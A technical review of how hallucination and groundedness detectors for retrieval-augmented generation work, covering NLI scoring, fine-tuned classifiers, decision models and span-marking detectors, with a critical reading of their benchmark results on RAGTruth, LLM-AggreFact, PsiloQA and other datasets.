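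1. Split the answer into claims of at most 60 tokens.
2. Discard claims that state no fact, using a small classifier.
3. Split the context into chunks.
4. Retrieve the chunks most relevant to each remaining claim.
5. Score each claim against its chunks with an NLI model.
6. Combine the scores, giving extra weight to unsupported claims.

Retrieval keeps the input within 512 tokens, but if the search misses the supporting chunk, the NLI model will call a grounded claim neutral.

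Gerner and colleagues report an F1 of 0.72 on RAGTruth with public models and 0.83 with their own NLI model and other improvements. The second figure would be close to the best detectors trained on RAGTruth if it measures F1 for identifying unsupported claims, as they say, but the results for each task make that doubtful. Every other detector in their comparison scores highest on turning business records into text, where ungrounded answers are most common, but their improved method scores lowest there (0.72) and much higher on questions (0.90) and summaries (0.86).

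We would expect this pattern if Gerner and colleagues counted grounded answers as positive. About 82% of RAGTruth's test answers to questions are grounded, so a method that labeled every answer grounded would have an F1 of 0.90 for the grounded class, the same as their method's score. If they did count grounded answers as positive, the published precision and recall imply that their method caught only about 45% of the ungrounded answers to questions. We can't safely rank it against other methods until someone publishes the counts.

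### Fine-tuning an NLI model on the task

Teams in the 2025 SciHal competition had to decide whether scientific abstracts entailed, contradicted or could not verify claims from a research assistant's answers. In *From RAG to Reality*, Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov (2025) started from the same public DeBERTa NLI model as Wang and colleagues, trained it further on the competition's examples and came fourth of nine teams. The winners, Schopf, Vladika and colleagues (2025), combined three such models by majority vote in *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection*. The scores below are averages of the F1 for the three classes, weighted by class size, so they aren't comparable with F1 for ungrounded cases alone.

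| Method | Team | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Three fine-tuned NLI models | Schopf and colleagues | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa NLI model | Galimzianova and colleagues | 0.58 |
| Classifier using embedding similarity and NLI probabilities | Galimzianova and colleagues | 0.51 |
| Prompted DeepSeek-R1 | Schopf and colleagues | 0.49 |
| Prompted Qwen3-8B, with examples | Galimzianova and colleagues | 0.45 |
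| Prompted GPT-4o, majority of ten runs | Schopf and colleagues | 0.43 |

Both teams conclude that small fine-tuned encoders beat prompting on this task. Part of the gap comes from how the organisers built the test set. They included only claims on which an expert and a language-model detector had disagreed, so the set is full of claims that are debatable or that language models tend to get wrong. They had also used a language model to falsify 75% of the claims, so most of the errors were produced by prompting.

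The labels follow no consistent rule either. Schopf and colleagues found near-identical claims with different labels, and some claims that the annotators accepted as entailed although minor details were missing. A fine-tuned model can learn the annotators' habits, whereas a prompted model applies the definitions in its prompt. DeBERTa reached an F1 of 0.57 when trained on disputed claims like those in the test set, compared with 0.50 when trained on claims that the expert and the detector had agreed about, so learning how these annotators settled hard cases evidently helped a good deal.

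Galimzianova and colleagues also published their model's errors on 360 development claims, which were easier than the test set. If contradicted and unverifiable claims are merged into one ungrounded class, the model's balanced accuracy is about 0.79. Even after training on examples of both, the model missed unverifiable additions much more often than contradictions. It accepted 29 of 89 unverifiable claims as entailed (33%), compared with 17 of 137 contradicted claims (12%).

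### Where the remaining errors come from

NLI models can miss errors when the evidence is related to the claim but less specific. *StepGap* (2026) describes a checker that combines NLI with a language model to test each step of an answer against its evidence. Six of 13 gaps it missed were of this kind, for example where the evidence gave a year but the step needed a full birth date. The NLI model detected the right person and a roughly matching fact, and returned "entailment".

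Comparisons cause the opposite error, false alarms. Answering "who died later?" requires combining two dates from earlier steps, but the NLI model in *StepGap* checked the conclusion only against its own evidence and often returned "neutral". Arithmetic poses a similar problem. To confirm that parts are covered for a year longer than labour, the model needs both periods and has to subtract one from the other. Because it gives its verdict in a single pass, without writing out intermediate steps, it may fail even with the right premise. Annotators, however, usually accept simple arithmetic as support.

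Small differences in spelling can affect a model's score too much or too little. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the context says that the Blue Ridge Mountains reach "about 2,000 ft". AlignScore gave a claim with "2,000 ft" a support score of 0.98, but only 0.02 when the claim said "2000 ft". When they changed "Marie Louise" to "Mari Louze" in another claim, the score fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. Training on altered names and numbers corrected both cases, with scores of 0.86 for "2000 ft" and 0.44 for the misspelt name.

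Splitting creates errors with pronouns. Suppose a manual reads "The X200 has a two-year warranty. It does not cover batteries." The second sentence can't clearly entail a claim about the X200 on its own, because "it" could refer to any warranty. The same problem occurs when the pronoun is in the answer. A language model that extracts claims could replace "it" with "the X200 warranty", but it can also correct a mistake in the answer without flagging it. HallDetect avoids that risk by copying claims word for word, which presumably leaves some pronouns unresolved.

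Questions, greetings and personal remarks need no support, but an NLI model will usually label them neutral. In an example from *TRUE*, a chatbot says it has never heard of stamps, then correctly explains a word from the context. The first remark isn't a factual claim about the context, but a remark like it can get the whole reply flagged. Such remarks caused errors in 10 of the 62 dialogue replies the researchers examined by hand. Deepchecks' filter is meant to remove these sentences before the NLI model runs, but any factual claim it removes by mistake goes unchecked.

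## Do classifiers trained for groundedness hold up on new material?

Unlike a general NLI model, a classifier trained on groundedness labels can learn how much paraphrase to accept or how to combine two passages. It can also learn patterns that hold only in its training data.

### From labelled pairs to a verdict

Each training example consists of a document, a claim and a label. Sharma, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *FISCAL*, describe a typical design for a classifier built on a language model. The prompt contains a fixed instruction, the claim and the document. The model has to answer with a single token, "yes" if the document supports the claim and "no" if it doesn't. Training minimises the loss

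L = −log P(correct token | claim, document).

For the claim "The warranty covers labour for two years", the correct token is "no". If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If the probability is only 0.1, the loss is 2.30, so confident mistakes lead to the largest corrections.

After training, the suspicion score is one minus the probability of "yes". Smaller classifiers built on encoders such as DeBERTa work on the same principle, except that their output layer returns the probability directly.

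Checking a claim costs little when the model outputs only one token. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, checking the benchmark's claims could cost $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with a small model on the user's own hardware. Those prices date from the time of Llama 3.1, but a long answer still needs many checks.

### Training pairs that need several facts at once

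Human labels are scarce, so most of these classifiers learn partly from synthetic examples. Simple synthetic errors, such as a changed name, teach a classifier little about claims whose support is spread over several sentences. The *MiniCheck* researchers therefore designed examples in which no single sentence is enough:

1. A language model splits a claim into single facts, such as "The X200's warranty covers labour for one year."
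2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination: "The X200 comes with the standard warranty" and "The standard warranty covers labour for one year."
3. GPT-4 writes a document containing all these sentences. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document with one of the sentences left out. This document doesn't support the claim, unless the missing information appears elsewhere, which GPT-4 checks.

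The two documents have mostly the same wording, so a classifier can't tell them apart by counting the words each shares with the claim. In a second method, GPT-4 summarises part of a real article, and the researchers then delete sentences from that part to find out which ones the summary depends on.

Bespoke Labs later developed MiniCheck-7B, the version used in most recent comparisons. Llama-3.1-405B generated its synthetic data, and the company has not disclosed how it selected that data.

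Four other classifiers often appear in the same comparisons. Patronus AI made Lynx, IBM made Granite Guardian, and Vectara made HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model. FactCG came from academic work on synthetic data. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) describes that work as extending MiniCheck's approach with knowledge graphs.

| Classifier | Base model | Training data | Output |
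|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | T5 encoder, 110 million parameters | Mostly undisclosed, but includes RAGTruth's training set | Score from 0 to 1 |
| Lynx | Llama 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters | Question-answering examples, some with inserted errors | Reasoning, then pass or fail |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | IBM's Granite, 8 billion parameters | Human-labelled and synthetic examples | Yes or no, with optional reasoning |
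| FactCG | DeBERTa-large | Synthetic claims that link facts through a knowledge graph | Probability of support |

HHEM's score on RAGTruth is not a test on new material, because its training included answers from the same dataset.

### What training on written reasoning added

Some newer classifiers write out their reasoning before the verdict. They are trained with the same loss on every token of the explanation and the label. Writing the reasoning first can help because the model can use it to reach the verdict. For example, a model that has just written "labour: one year" can compare that with the two years in the claim.

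HalluGuard, released in October 2025, is a 4-billion-parameter model trained to detect ungrounded claims. Bergeron and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B rewrite web documents in 18 styles and write one grounded or ungrounded claim for each, which produced 86,024 claims. A large model (Qwen3-32B) and a small one (Qwen3-0.6B) then judged every claim and wrote a justification. Bergeron and colleagues kept the 75,360 examples in which the large model's verdict matched the intended label and two other language models chose its response over the small model's. They used these examples to train HalluGuard to prefer the large model's responses.

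HalluGuard's average balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact is 75.7%, halfway between its base model, Qwen3-4B (73.8%), and its large teacher model (77.6%). Both small models reasoned before answering, so this is a fair test of the extra training. But nearly all of the gain came from two of the eleven datasets, WiCE (68.9% to 80.1%) and ClaimVerify (64.8% to 73.6%). Scores fell slightly on five datasets, and on RAGTruth, the dataset closest to a working RAG system, accuracy rose only from 83.7% to 84.0%.

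The results look far more dramatic for an even smaller model. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on explanations written by GPT-4o-mini. They also trained a version on the labels alone.

| Model | LLM-AggreFact (balanced accuracy, %) | SciFact (balanced accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, direct answer | 55.7 | – |
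| Gemma 3 1B, prompted to reason | 51.4 | – |
| Gemma 3 1B, trained on labels | 57.5 | 21.7 |
| ThinknCheck, trained on reasoning and labels | 78.1 | 64.7 |
| AlignScore, 355 million parameters | 70.4 | – |
| MiniCheck-7B | 77.4 | 50.0 |

ThinknCheck scores 20.6 points lower when it is trained on labels without reasoning, and Rao and colleagues conclude that reasoning is essential. That is doubtful, because AlignScore also writes no reasoning and has about a third of ThinknCheck's parameters, yet it scores 12.9 points higher than the version trained on labels. It seems more likely that something went wrong when they trained or ran that version.

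Its SciFact score suggests the same thing. At 21.7%, the model does much worse than a coin toss. Reversing its verdicts would give 78.3%, the best result in the column, but it probably didn't learn the task backwards. The scoring program may have counted unreadable answers as wrong. Qwen3-0.6B has a similarly odd score of 14.9% on RAGTruth in Bergeron and colleagues' results.

ThinknCheck's narrow lead over MiniCheck-7B also needs a caveat, because ThinknCheck was trained on examples from LLM-AggreFact's development set. It had therefore already learned from claims in the same datasets, labelled under the same rules. Rao and colleagues also dropped the 21% of examples on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the human label, which removed hard cases as well as labelling mistakes. A score of 78.1% is impressive for a 1-billion-parameter model, but it doesn't measure how well the model handles unfamiliar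 material.

Reinforcement learning worked less well than training the model to copy explanations. When Rao and colleagues continued training with rewards for correct verdicts in the right format, the score fell to 74.2%. The model had become more likely to answer "yes" when a claim reused the document's phrases. Embedding similarity is unreliable for the same reason.

### Decision models and the LLM-AggreFact ranking

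*GLiDE* (2026) describes how a decision model can produce probabilities without writing any text. The prompt contains a context, a question and a list of options, each with a one-letter code, and ends with "Answer: (", so the next token should be the code of an option. For a claim about a warranty, the options might be (A) supported, (B) contradicted and (C) not mentioned. A single pass gives the model's probabilities for A, B and C as the next token, and rescaling these to add up to 1 gives a probability for each verdict.

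MiniCheck-7B's "yes" or "no" works in much the same way. Decision models differ mainly in that they also handle tasks such as spam detection and ranking search results. TypeSafe released the first prominent one, Jev, on 15 September 2026, and Le Fil IA's *20 alternatives à Jev* (2026) counted at least twenty alternatives about four weeks later. Several are open language models with extra training. For example, Cloudflare built Clef on Qwen3.8-27B, and Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke-Nimble-9B-v3* is an adapter, a small set of added weights, for Qwen3.5-9B.

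These classifiers can also be cheap. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output, and answers many questions about one document in parallel (Willison, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, 2026). That makes it attractive as a first check before a more expensive model. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) tests this arrangement.

Decision models held the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard when Hobbs and Hinson last checked the published scores on 15 November 2026. The table also includes MiniCheck-7B for comparison.

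| Model (balanced accuracy, %) | Maker | Average of 11 datasets | RAGTruth | WiCE | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | Bespoke Labs | 79.5 | 90.5 | 87.1 | 60.4 |
| Clef | Cloudflare | 79.0 | 87.3 | 85.8 | 59.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | Perplexity | 78.7 | 89.0 | 87.1 | 60.6 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | TypeSafe | 78.7 | 87.0 | 83.9 | 59.9 |
| d1-ultra | Liquid AI | 78.5 | 89.2 | 82.7 | 60.2 |
| MiniCheck-7B | Bespoke Labs | 77.4 | 84.0 | 83.0 | 59.2 |

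The order of the leaderboard's top five means little, because sampling error alone can shift an average score by about a point and the leaderboard includes no confidence intervals.

The leaderboard's average adds to the uncertainty because it gives every dataset equal weight, however small. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims, so catching one more of them raises balanced accuracy there by 0.88 points (half of 1/57) and the overall average by 0.08. Catching thirteen more raises the overall average by a full point. An unsupported claim in RAGTruth affects the average about a twentieth as much.

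The ranking also depends on the choice of datasets. Without WiCE, a set of 358 claims from Wikipedia, Decider would fall from third place to fifth. Nimble-v4-max would still be first, but only 0.3 points ahead of Clef.

MiniCheck-7B dates from 2024, and a model from two years later with nearly four times as many parameters is only 2.1 points better on average. Its largest gain, 6.5 points, is on RAGTruth. Labeling errors may be part of the reason for the slow progress, since a detector is marked wrong when it correctly judges a claim that the annotators mislabeled. The test labels are also public, so any of these models may have seen some of them in training, as Hobbs and Hinson acknowledge.

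Classifiers with similar average scores can make different kinds of errors. The two decision models in Hobbs and Hinson's system, used alone with a threshold of 0.5, accepted about 89% of supported claims but flagged only about 67% of unsupported ones. The leaderboard doesn't allow tuning the threshold for each dataset, although LLM-AggreFact recommends trying it in practice.

### Science, finance and experts' questions

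A classifier trained on synthetic errors can far outperform prompted models on errors of the same kind but barely beat them on other material. Bai and colleagues trained one on 15,660 examples, most with errors that a language model had inserted in one of nine ways, such as swapping two names or turning a forecast into a fact. On a test set made the same way, its average accuracy was 92.3%, compared with 64.7% for the best prompted model, GPT-4o. On FRANK, a set of human-labelled summaries, it scored 77.2%, compared with 77.1% for the best prompted model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Both prompted models had one example in their prompts. The lead shrank partly because the first task was to name the type of error, which the classifier had been trained to do, while the second was only to decide whether there was an error.

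SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with research abstracts, looks like the clearest failure of transfer. MiniCheck-7B's balanced accuracy there was 50.0%, no better than chance, and ThinknCheck's was 64.7%, which is better but still modest. MiniCheck-7B may have given every claim the same verdict, since that always produces exactly 50.0% and random guessing on a few hundred claims rarely would. If so, the cause might be a badly placed threshold or a problem with the input format, and the model might still rank scientific claims usefully. An AUROC would help show whether it does.

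Small classifiers are also unreliable when support for a claim depends on arithmetic, even if they write out their reasoning. Rao and colleagues turned school maths problems into documents, each with one claim that gives the right answer and one that gives a plausible wrong answer. ThinknCheck, which writes out its reasoning, judged 52.2% of these claims correctly and MiniCheck-7B judged 51.3%, while guessing would get about 50%. A version of ThinknCheck whose training included 398 of these maths claims and 614 scientific ones reached 61.0%.

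The evidence from finance is more detailed. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to build training data from financial documents. The model extracted claims about numbers, reworded some of them, and edited the documents to contradict or omit others. They fine-tuned MiniCheck-7B on these 14,304 examples and tested it on their own data and two outside benchmarks, FinDVer and Fin-Fact. They count supported claims as positive, so their "recall" is the share of supported claims that the detector passes. The shares of unsupported claims caught are calculated here from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

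| Test set | Supported claims passed, before and after training | Unsupported claims caught, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| FISCAL's own data | 58.2% → 85.0% | 85% → 88% |
| FinDVer | 45.6% → 58.4% | 93% → 93% |
| Fin-Fact | 38.6% → 47.4% | about 90% → about 88% |

Before the extra training, MiniCheck-7B caught most of the unsupported financial claims, but on both outside benchmarks it also flagged more than half of the claims that the documents supported. The decision models tended to make the opposite error on LLM-AggreFact, which is a good reason not to reuse a threshold from one domain in another. A more lenient threshold might remove some of MiniCheck-7B's false alarms without retraining.

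Domain training helped on all three test sets, but less on the two from elsewhere. Balanced accuracy rose by 15 points on FISCAL's own data, 6 on FinDVer and roughly 4 on Fin-Fact. Training on reworded claims seems to have been especially important. When Sharma and colleagues left them out, the classifier passed only 53.0% of the supported claims in their own test set, fewer than before training. However, the same rewording step helped create that test set, so the result may overstate how much training on reworded claims helps with real documents.

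The leading systems all score about equally poorly on ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions from specialists in many fields. The top five decision models score between 59.0% and 60.6%, as do MiniCheck-7B, HalluGuard and GPT-4o. The untrained Qwen3-4B scores only slightly lower, at 57.5%. On WiCE, by contrast, training raised the same Qwen model's score by 11 points.

Being stricter doesn't improve balanced accuracy on ExpertQA. One of Hobbs and Hinson's decision models passes 70% of supported claims and catches 51% of unsupported ones, while the stricter one passes 63% and catches 57%. Both have a balanced accuracy between 60% and 61%. Models of very different sizes and training all get about the same low score. A likely explanation is that the labels partly reflect something missing from the supplied text, such as an expert's own knowledge. The 60% score is therefore not a good measure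 of how these classifiers would perform on expert material with cleaner labels.

### Do classifiers age?

Language models change quickly, so a classifier trained on the errors of older ones may miss those of newer ones. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, written partly by Vectara staff, notes that older datasets mostly contain summaries from systems that predate ChatGPT, and that newer models may make subtler errors. The paper tests detectors on summaries from both older and newer models. In the results below, each detector judged whole summaries.

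| Detector (balanced accuracy, %) | Summaries by pre-ChatGPT systems | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval meeting summaries | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0 | 78.9 | 53.4 | 56.5 | 50.5 |
| AlignScore-large | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 |
| HHEM-2.1 | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 |

HHEM-1.0 and AlignScore seem to do worse on newer summaries. Both are close to chance on summaries by models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, although HHEM-1.0 nearly matches GPT-4o on older summaries. MiniCheck-7B does about equally well on the first three sets, so any decline on newer summaries doesn't affect all trained classifiers. FaithBench can't settle whether classifiers hold up, because it selected passages based on disagreements among detectors that included HHEM-2.1 and GPT-4o.

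The columns differ in their documents and annotators as well as their age. When a language model first split the RAGTruth summaries into claims, AlignScore's balanced accuracy rose from 52.8% to 67.9%, and HHEM-1.0's from 53.4% to 66.2%. Much of their apparent decline on newer material in that dataset therefore came from judging a whole summary at once. Splitting didn't help either classifier on the meeting summaries, where both stayed below 57%.

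Newer training data may reverse some of the drop in performance. Between versions 1.0 and 2.1, HHEM gained 11 points on RAGTruth summaries and 13 on the meeting summaries, and lost 2 on the older ones. Vectara changed more than the data, so these gains may not all come from the data. The gain on meeting summaries is more convincing than the gain on RAGTruth, which was part of the new training set.

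A proper test would have old and new models answer from the same documents, have the same people label the responses, and run an unchanged classifier on all the answers. The result would also matter for Vectara's leaderboard, which uses HHEM to rank new language models. On the leaderboard of 22 October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had ungrounded rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, according to Hobbs and Hinson, while GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had 5.6%. If HHEM is worse at judging recent writing, some of that difference could come from the detector rather than the models.

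## Can a detector mark the exact unsupported words?

If a detector only flags an answer as ungrounded, the reader still has to find the error. Span detectors usually mark it in about the right place, but their marks often start or end at different words from a human annotator's.

### From token probabilities to marked words

Most span detectors use token classification. An encoder takes the context, question and answer together and returns the probability that each answer token is ungrounded. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) describes the usual training method, in which an answer token has the label 1 if an annotator marked it as ungrounded and 0 otherwise. The context and question tokens have no labels, so they serve only as evidence.

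An encoder uses the words on both sides of a token, so the probability for "labour" in the warranty answer can depend on "two years" later in the sentence as well as on "one year" in the context. Suppose a detector returns these values for the answer's first sentence.

| The | warranty | covers | parts | and | labour | for | two | years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

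LettuceDetect flags tokens that score above 0.5 and joins neighbouring flagged tokens, which gives the span "labour for two years". At a threshold of 0.6, "for" would not be flagged, and the same error would split into two spans. If every word of "Claims must be filed online" scores above 0.8, the whole sentence becomes another span.

### LettuceDetect and its rivals on RAGTruth

LettuceDetect builds on ModernBERT, an encoder that accepts up to 8,192 tokens. Kovács and Recski trained two versions on RAGTruth, a base model with 150 million parameters and a large one with 396 million, and capped the input at 4,096 tokens. Every RAGTruth example fits within that cap, since the longest has 2,632 tokens, but many contexts in TRIVIA+ would not. The models process 30 to 60 examples per second on one GPU.

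The table compares LettuceDetect with the baselines that Kovács and Recski chose and with newer results from *SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026). Luna is an earlier encoder, and RAG-HAT is a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The published recall figures imply that 943 of the 2,700 test answers are ungrounded, and the score for flagging every answer follows from that count.

| Detector on RAGTruth (F1, %) | Marked characters | Whole answers |
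|---|---|---|
| Flag every answer | – | 52 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, prompted | 12.8 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | 28.3 | 63.4 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 42.9 | – |
| o3, prompted | 51.8 | – |
| Luna | – | 65.4 |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | 52.7 | 78.7 |
| RAG-HAT | – | 83.9 |
| LettuceDetect, base | 55.4 | 76.1 |
| LettuceDetect, large | 58.9 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 58.7 | 84.7 |
| SOPO (Qwen3-4B with further training) | 63.3 | 84.8 |

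The large LettuceDetect model's F1 for whole answers was 79.2% overall, but it varied widely by task. It was 88.5% on descriptions of businesses, where about 64% of the answers are ungrounded, so flagging all of them would score 78%. GPT-4-turbo scored 78.3% there with perfect recall, so it must have flagged nearly every answer. On summaries, LettuceDetect scored 59.7% and missed 44% of the ungrounded ones.

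GPT-5 found 71% of the characters that the annotators marked, compared with 54% for the large LettuceDetect model. But GPT-5's precision was only 31%, so it marked about 2.3 times as much text as the annotators did. It may have marked extra text around real errors, and it may also have found errors that the annotators missed. A model trained on RAGTruth has an advantage because it has learned where these annotators usually start and stop marking.

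SOPO writes out its reasoning and then lists the ungrounded spans. Dong and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on example responses, then used reinforcement learning with character-level F1 as the reward. When the model scored poorly in training, a larger model often generated a critique of its reasoning and a guiding question, without revealing the answer, and the small model tried again. The larger model is not used at test time.

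This further training raised F1 for marked characters from 58.7% to 63.3%, but F1 for whole answers barely changed. The model seems to have improved at locating errors but not at deciding whether an answer contains one. Across repeated test runs, SOPO scored 3.9 points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning on marked characters, with an interval from 1.3 to 6.6. But Dong and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs could explain part of the gap.

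### Where an error begins and ends

In an example on the project page for KR Labs' *LettuceDetect*, the context gives France's population as 67 million and the answer gives it as 69 million. The detector marks the entire sentence about the population, with a confidence of 0.99. That output could get almost any score, depending on how much of the sentence the annotator tends to mark.

| Annotator's mark | Characters | F1 for marking the whole sentence |
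|---|---|---|
| "69" | 2 | 0.10 |
| "69 million" | 10 | 0.40 |
| The whole sentence | 39 | 0.99 |

Marking the number, the phrase or the whole sentence is defensible, because the number needs changing, the phrase is the smallest meaningful unit, and the sentence is false. Boundary disagreements lower scores most for short spans, and Dong and colleagues note that moving a boundary by one token can cut F1 from 1.0 to 0.2. The boundaries would differ by one token if the annotator marked "2" and the detector marked "2 million".

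Sometimes the error isn't in any particular word. Kovács and Recski quote a RAGTruth answer that says the third quartile "splits the highest 75% of the data". The passage has "lowest 75% (or highest 25%)", so changing either "highest" or "75%" would fix it. The annotator marked both. The same answer calls the median the middle value of the lower half, although the passage says that the median splits the data in half. That looks like another contradiction, but the annotator left it unmarked, so a detector that flagged it would lose precision.

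RAGTruth's annotators agreed less often on spans than on whole answers. Labelling conventions also differ between datasets. *CORTEX* (2026) uses a dataset that labels only whole sentences, and it treats every token in an ungrounded sentence as ungrounded. A detector trained on those labels would learn to mark whole sentences and then do badly on RAGTruth's shorter spans, even if it found every error.

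How precisely a detector must mark the unsupported words depends on how its output is used. A person reviewing the warranty answer will find the problem whether the detector marks "labour" or the whole sentence. A program that deletes the marked words needs more precision. Deleting "and labour" leaves a correct sentence, but deleting "labour for two years" leaves "The warranty covers parts and".

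### Errors with no words to mark

A token classifier can only label words in the answer. Suppose the sentence in a manual is "The warranty does not cover batteries" and the answer is "The warranty does cover batteries." The missing word is "not", so the annotator has to mark nearby words, such as "does cover".

Missing exceptions are harder. If the manual excludes batteries and the answer is "Parts are covered for two years", one annotator may accept the answer as incomplete but supported, while another may mark "Parts" as too broad. If an answer correctly gives the period for parts and never mentions labour, nothing in it is ungrounded, even if the customer needed to know about labour. Finding such omissions requires the opposite check, which looks for important statements in the context that the answer leaves out.

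### Outside RAGTruth

*CORTEX* describes RAGTruth as the only public RAG benchmark with human labels fine enough to test token-level detection, so most of the evidence about LettuceDetect comes from the dataset it was trained on. Bouke left it out of his comparison for that reason.

In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) tested the large version on their own dataset, RAGognize, which contains questions about facts that appeared on Wikipedia after May 2024. For half of the prompts, they withheld the passage with the answer. Four Llama and Mistral models answered the prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the ungrounded words.

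| LettuceDetect, large (AUROC, %) | RAGTruth questions | RAGognize | HDM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 95.6 | 61.0 | 69.0 |
| Whole answers | 91.9 | 65.8 | 60.9 |

The scores for whole answers fell about as far as those for tokens, so differences in how words were marked can't explain most of this drop. LettuceDetect still did well on some new data, with an AUROC for whole answers between 93% and 97% on questions about well-known subjects when a passage was supplied. RAGognize may be difficult because many of its contexts don't contain the answer. Its labels are also less certain, since one person checked 100 answers and judged each answer as a whole without checking the marked words.

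Token scores can also have a high AUROC but a low F1. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), a small recurrent network reached an AUROC of 0.845 on RAGTruth tokens but an F1 of only 0.24.

The training method seems to transfer better than the trained model does. Verdha (2025), in *Multilingual Hallucination Detection for RAG applications*, trained the same kind of detector on RAGBench and reached an AUROC of 0.84, better than earlier methods. A version that classified whole sentences was less effective.

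Other teams have adapted the method to new languages. In KR Labs' *LettuceDetect Goes Multilingual*, a language model translated RAGTruth into six languages while keeping the tags around ungrounded words. Detectors built on EuroBERT, a multilingual encoder whose larger version has 610 million parameters, scored between 73% and 77% F1 on the translated answers, compared with 59% to 62% for GPT-4.1-mini prompted with examples to find the spans. *Turk-LettuceDetect* (2025) uses the same approach for Turkish, and *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) adds Danish and Icelandic with synthetic training answers.

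### PsiloQA

Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, built a larger dataset without human labelling. PsiloQA covers 14 languages, including Arabic, Basque, Chinese, Finnish and Hindi, and has 63,792 training examples. They made it in four steps:

1. GPT-4o writes a question and a correct answer from a Wikipedia passage.
2. One of 24 language models answers the question without seeing the passage.
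3. GPT-4o compares that answer with the passage and the correct answer, and tags the words that don't match.
4. Filters remove subjective or incomplete questions, refusals and broken tags.

Labelling cost about $535, while Rykov and colleagues estimate that RAGTruth's question-answering labels cost about $3,000. The errors are natural, but they come from failures of memory, whereas a RAG system's errors mostly come from misreading or embellishing the passages it is given. About 80% of the answers contain an error, far more than in RAGTruth.

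Three annotators marked 100 of the English test answers. The overlap between two annotators, measured as intersection over union, averaged 76.8%. GPT-4o's marks overlapped by 71.0% with the text that at least one annotator had marked. GPT-4o therefore places its marks about as consistently as people do in English. Rykov and colleagues didn't repeat this check in the other languages.

| Detector on English PsiloQA | Average overlap (%) |
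|---|---|
| Three methods based on the probabilities of the answer's words | 45.7 each |
| LettuceDetect, base | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, prompted with three examples | 40.0 |
| ModernBERT, trained on PsiloQA | 68.2 |
| mmBERT, trained on PsiloQA | 70.7 |

The methods in the first row have identical scores, most likely because every threshold that Rykov and colleagues tuned for them marked the whole answer. If so, LettuceDetect did slightly worse than marking everything. SOPO's F1 of 73.9% on PsiloQA, without training on it, is also less impressive than it looks, because marking everything earns a high score when so much of the text is wrong. Parchiev and colleagues found, using an untrained 4-billion-parameter model, that prompting can fail completely on this task.

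mmBERT, a multilingual encoder, scored 70.7%, which is close to the overlap between two people. But its training and test labels both come from GPT-4o, so it probably scored well partly by copying GPT-4o's marking habits. In the other languages its overlap ranged from 48.8% in Czech to 76.6% in Farsi.

### Mu-SHROOM

Mu-SHROOM was a 2025 competition to mark wrong spans in the output of general-purpose models, using human labels in the same 14 languages. Its test set has about 100 to 150 answers per language. The errors are not limited to conflicts with supplied documents, so the results are only indirect evidence about groundedness. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vazquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,618 submissions from 43 teams and names high annotator disagreement as one of the main difficulties.

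*MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi, 2025) used only prompted language models. One extracted suspicious spans, and three others voted on each. Approximate text matching then located the extracted words in the answer, which helps because a language model may not copy them exactly. The system came first in Arabic and Basque and second in German, Swedish and Finnish.

Rykov and colleagues later tested mmBERT on the same data after training it on PsiloQA. Its average overlap ranged from 38.2% in Chinese to 72.6% in Italian. In English, training on PsiloQA's English part gave 58.5%, and training on RAGTruth's questions gave 40.3%. The researchers suggest that PsiloQA's larger size may explain the difference. PsiloQA's similarity to the test data is at least as plausible an explanation, because its answers come from the same models as Mu-SHROOM's. On two other benchmarks, the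 overlap differed by less than three points between the two training sets.

### From marked words to a verdict on the answer

The usual rule is to call an answer ungrounded if the detector marks anything in it. Ridder and colleagues do the equivalent with scores, giving each answer the highest probability among its tokens. This follows the definition of an ungrounded answer, but it makes false alarms more likely as answers get longer. If a detector wrongly flagged one grounded token in 500, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag 6% of fully grounded answers with 30 tokens and 45% of those with 300. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the true increase should be smaller.

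On the German translation of RAGTruth, GPT-4.1-mini caught 95% of the ungrounded answers, but only 45% of the answers it flagged were ungrounded. Given the share of ungrounded answers in the test set, it must have flagged about 63% of the grounded ones. The larger EuroBERT detector caught 73% of the ungrounded answers and flagged about 12% of the grounded ones.

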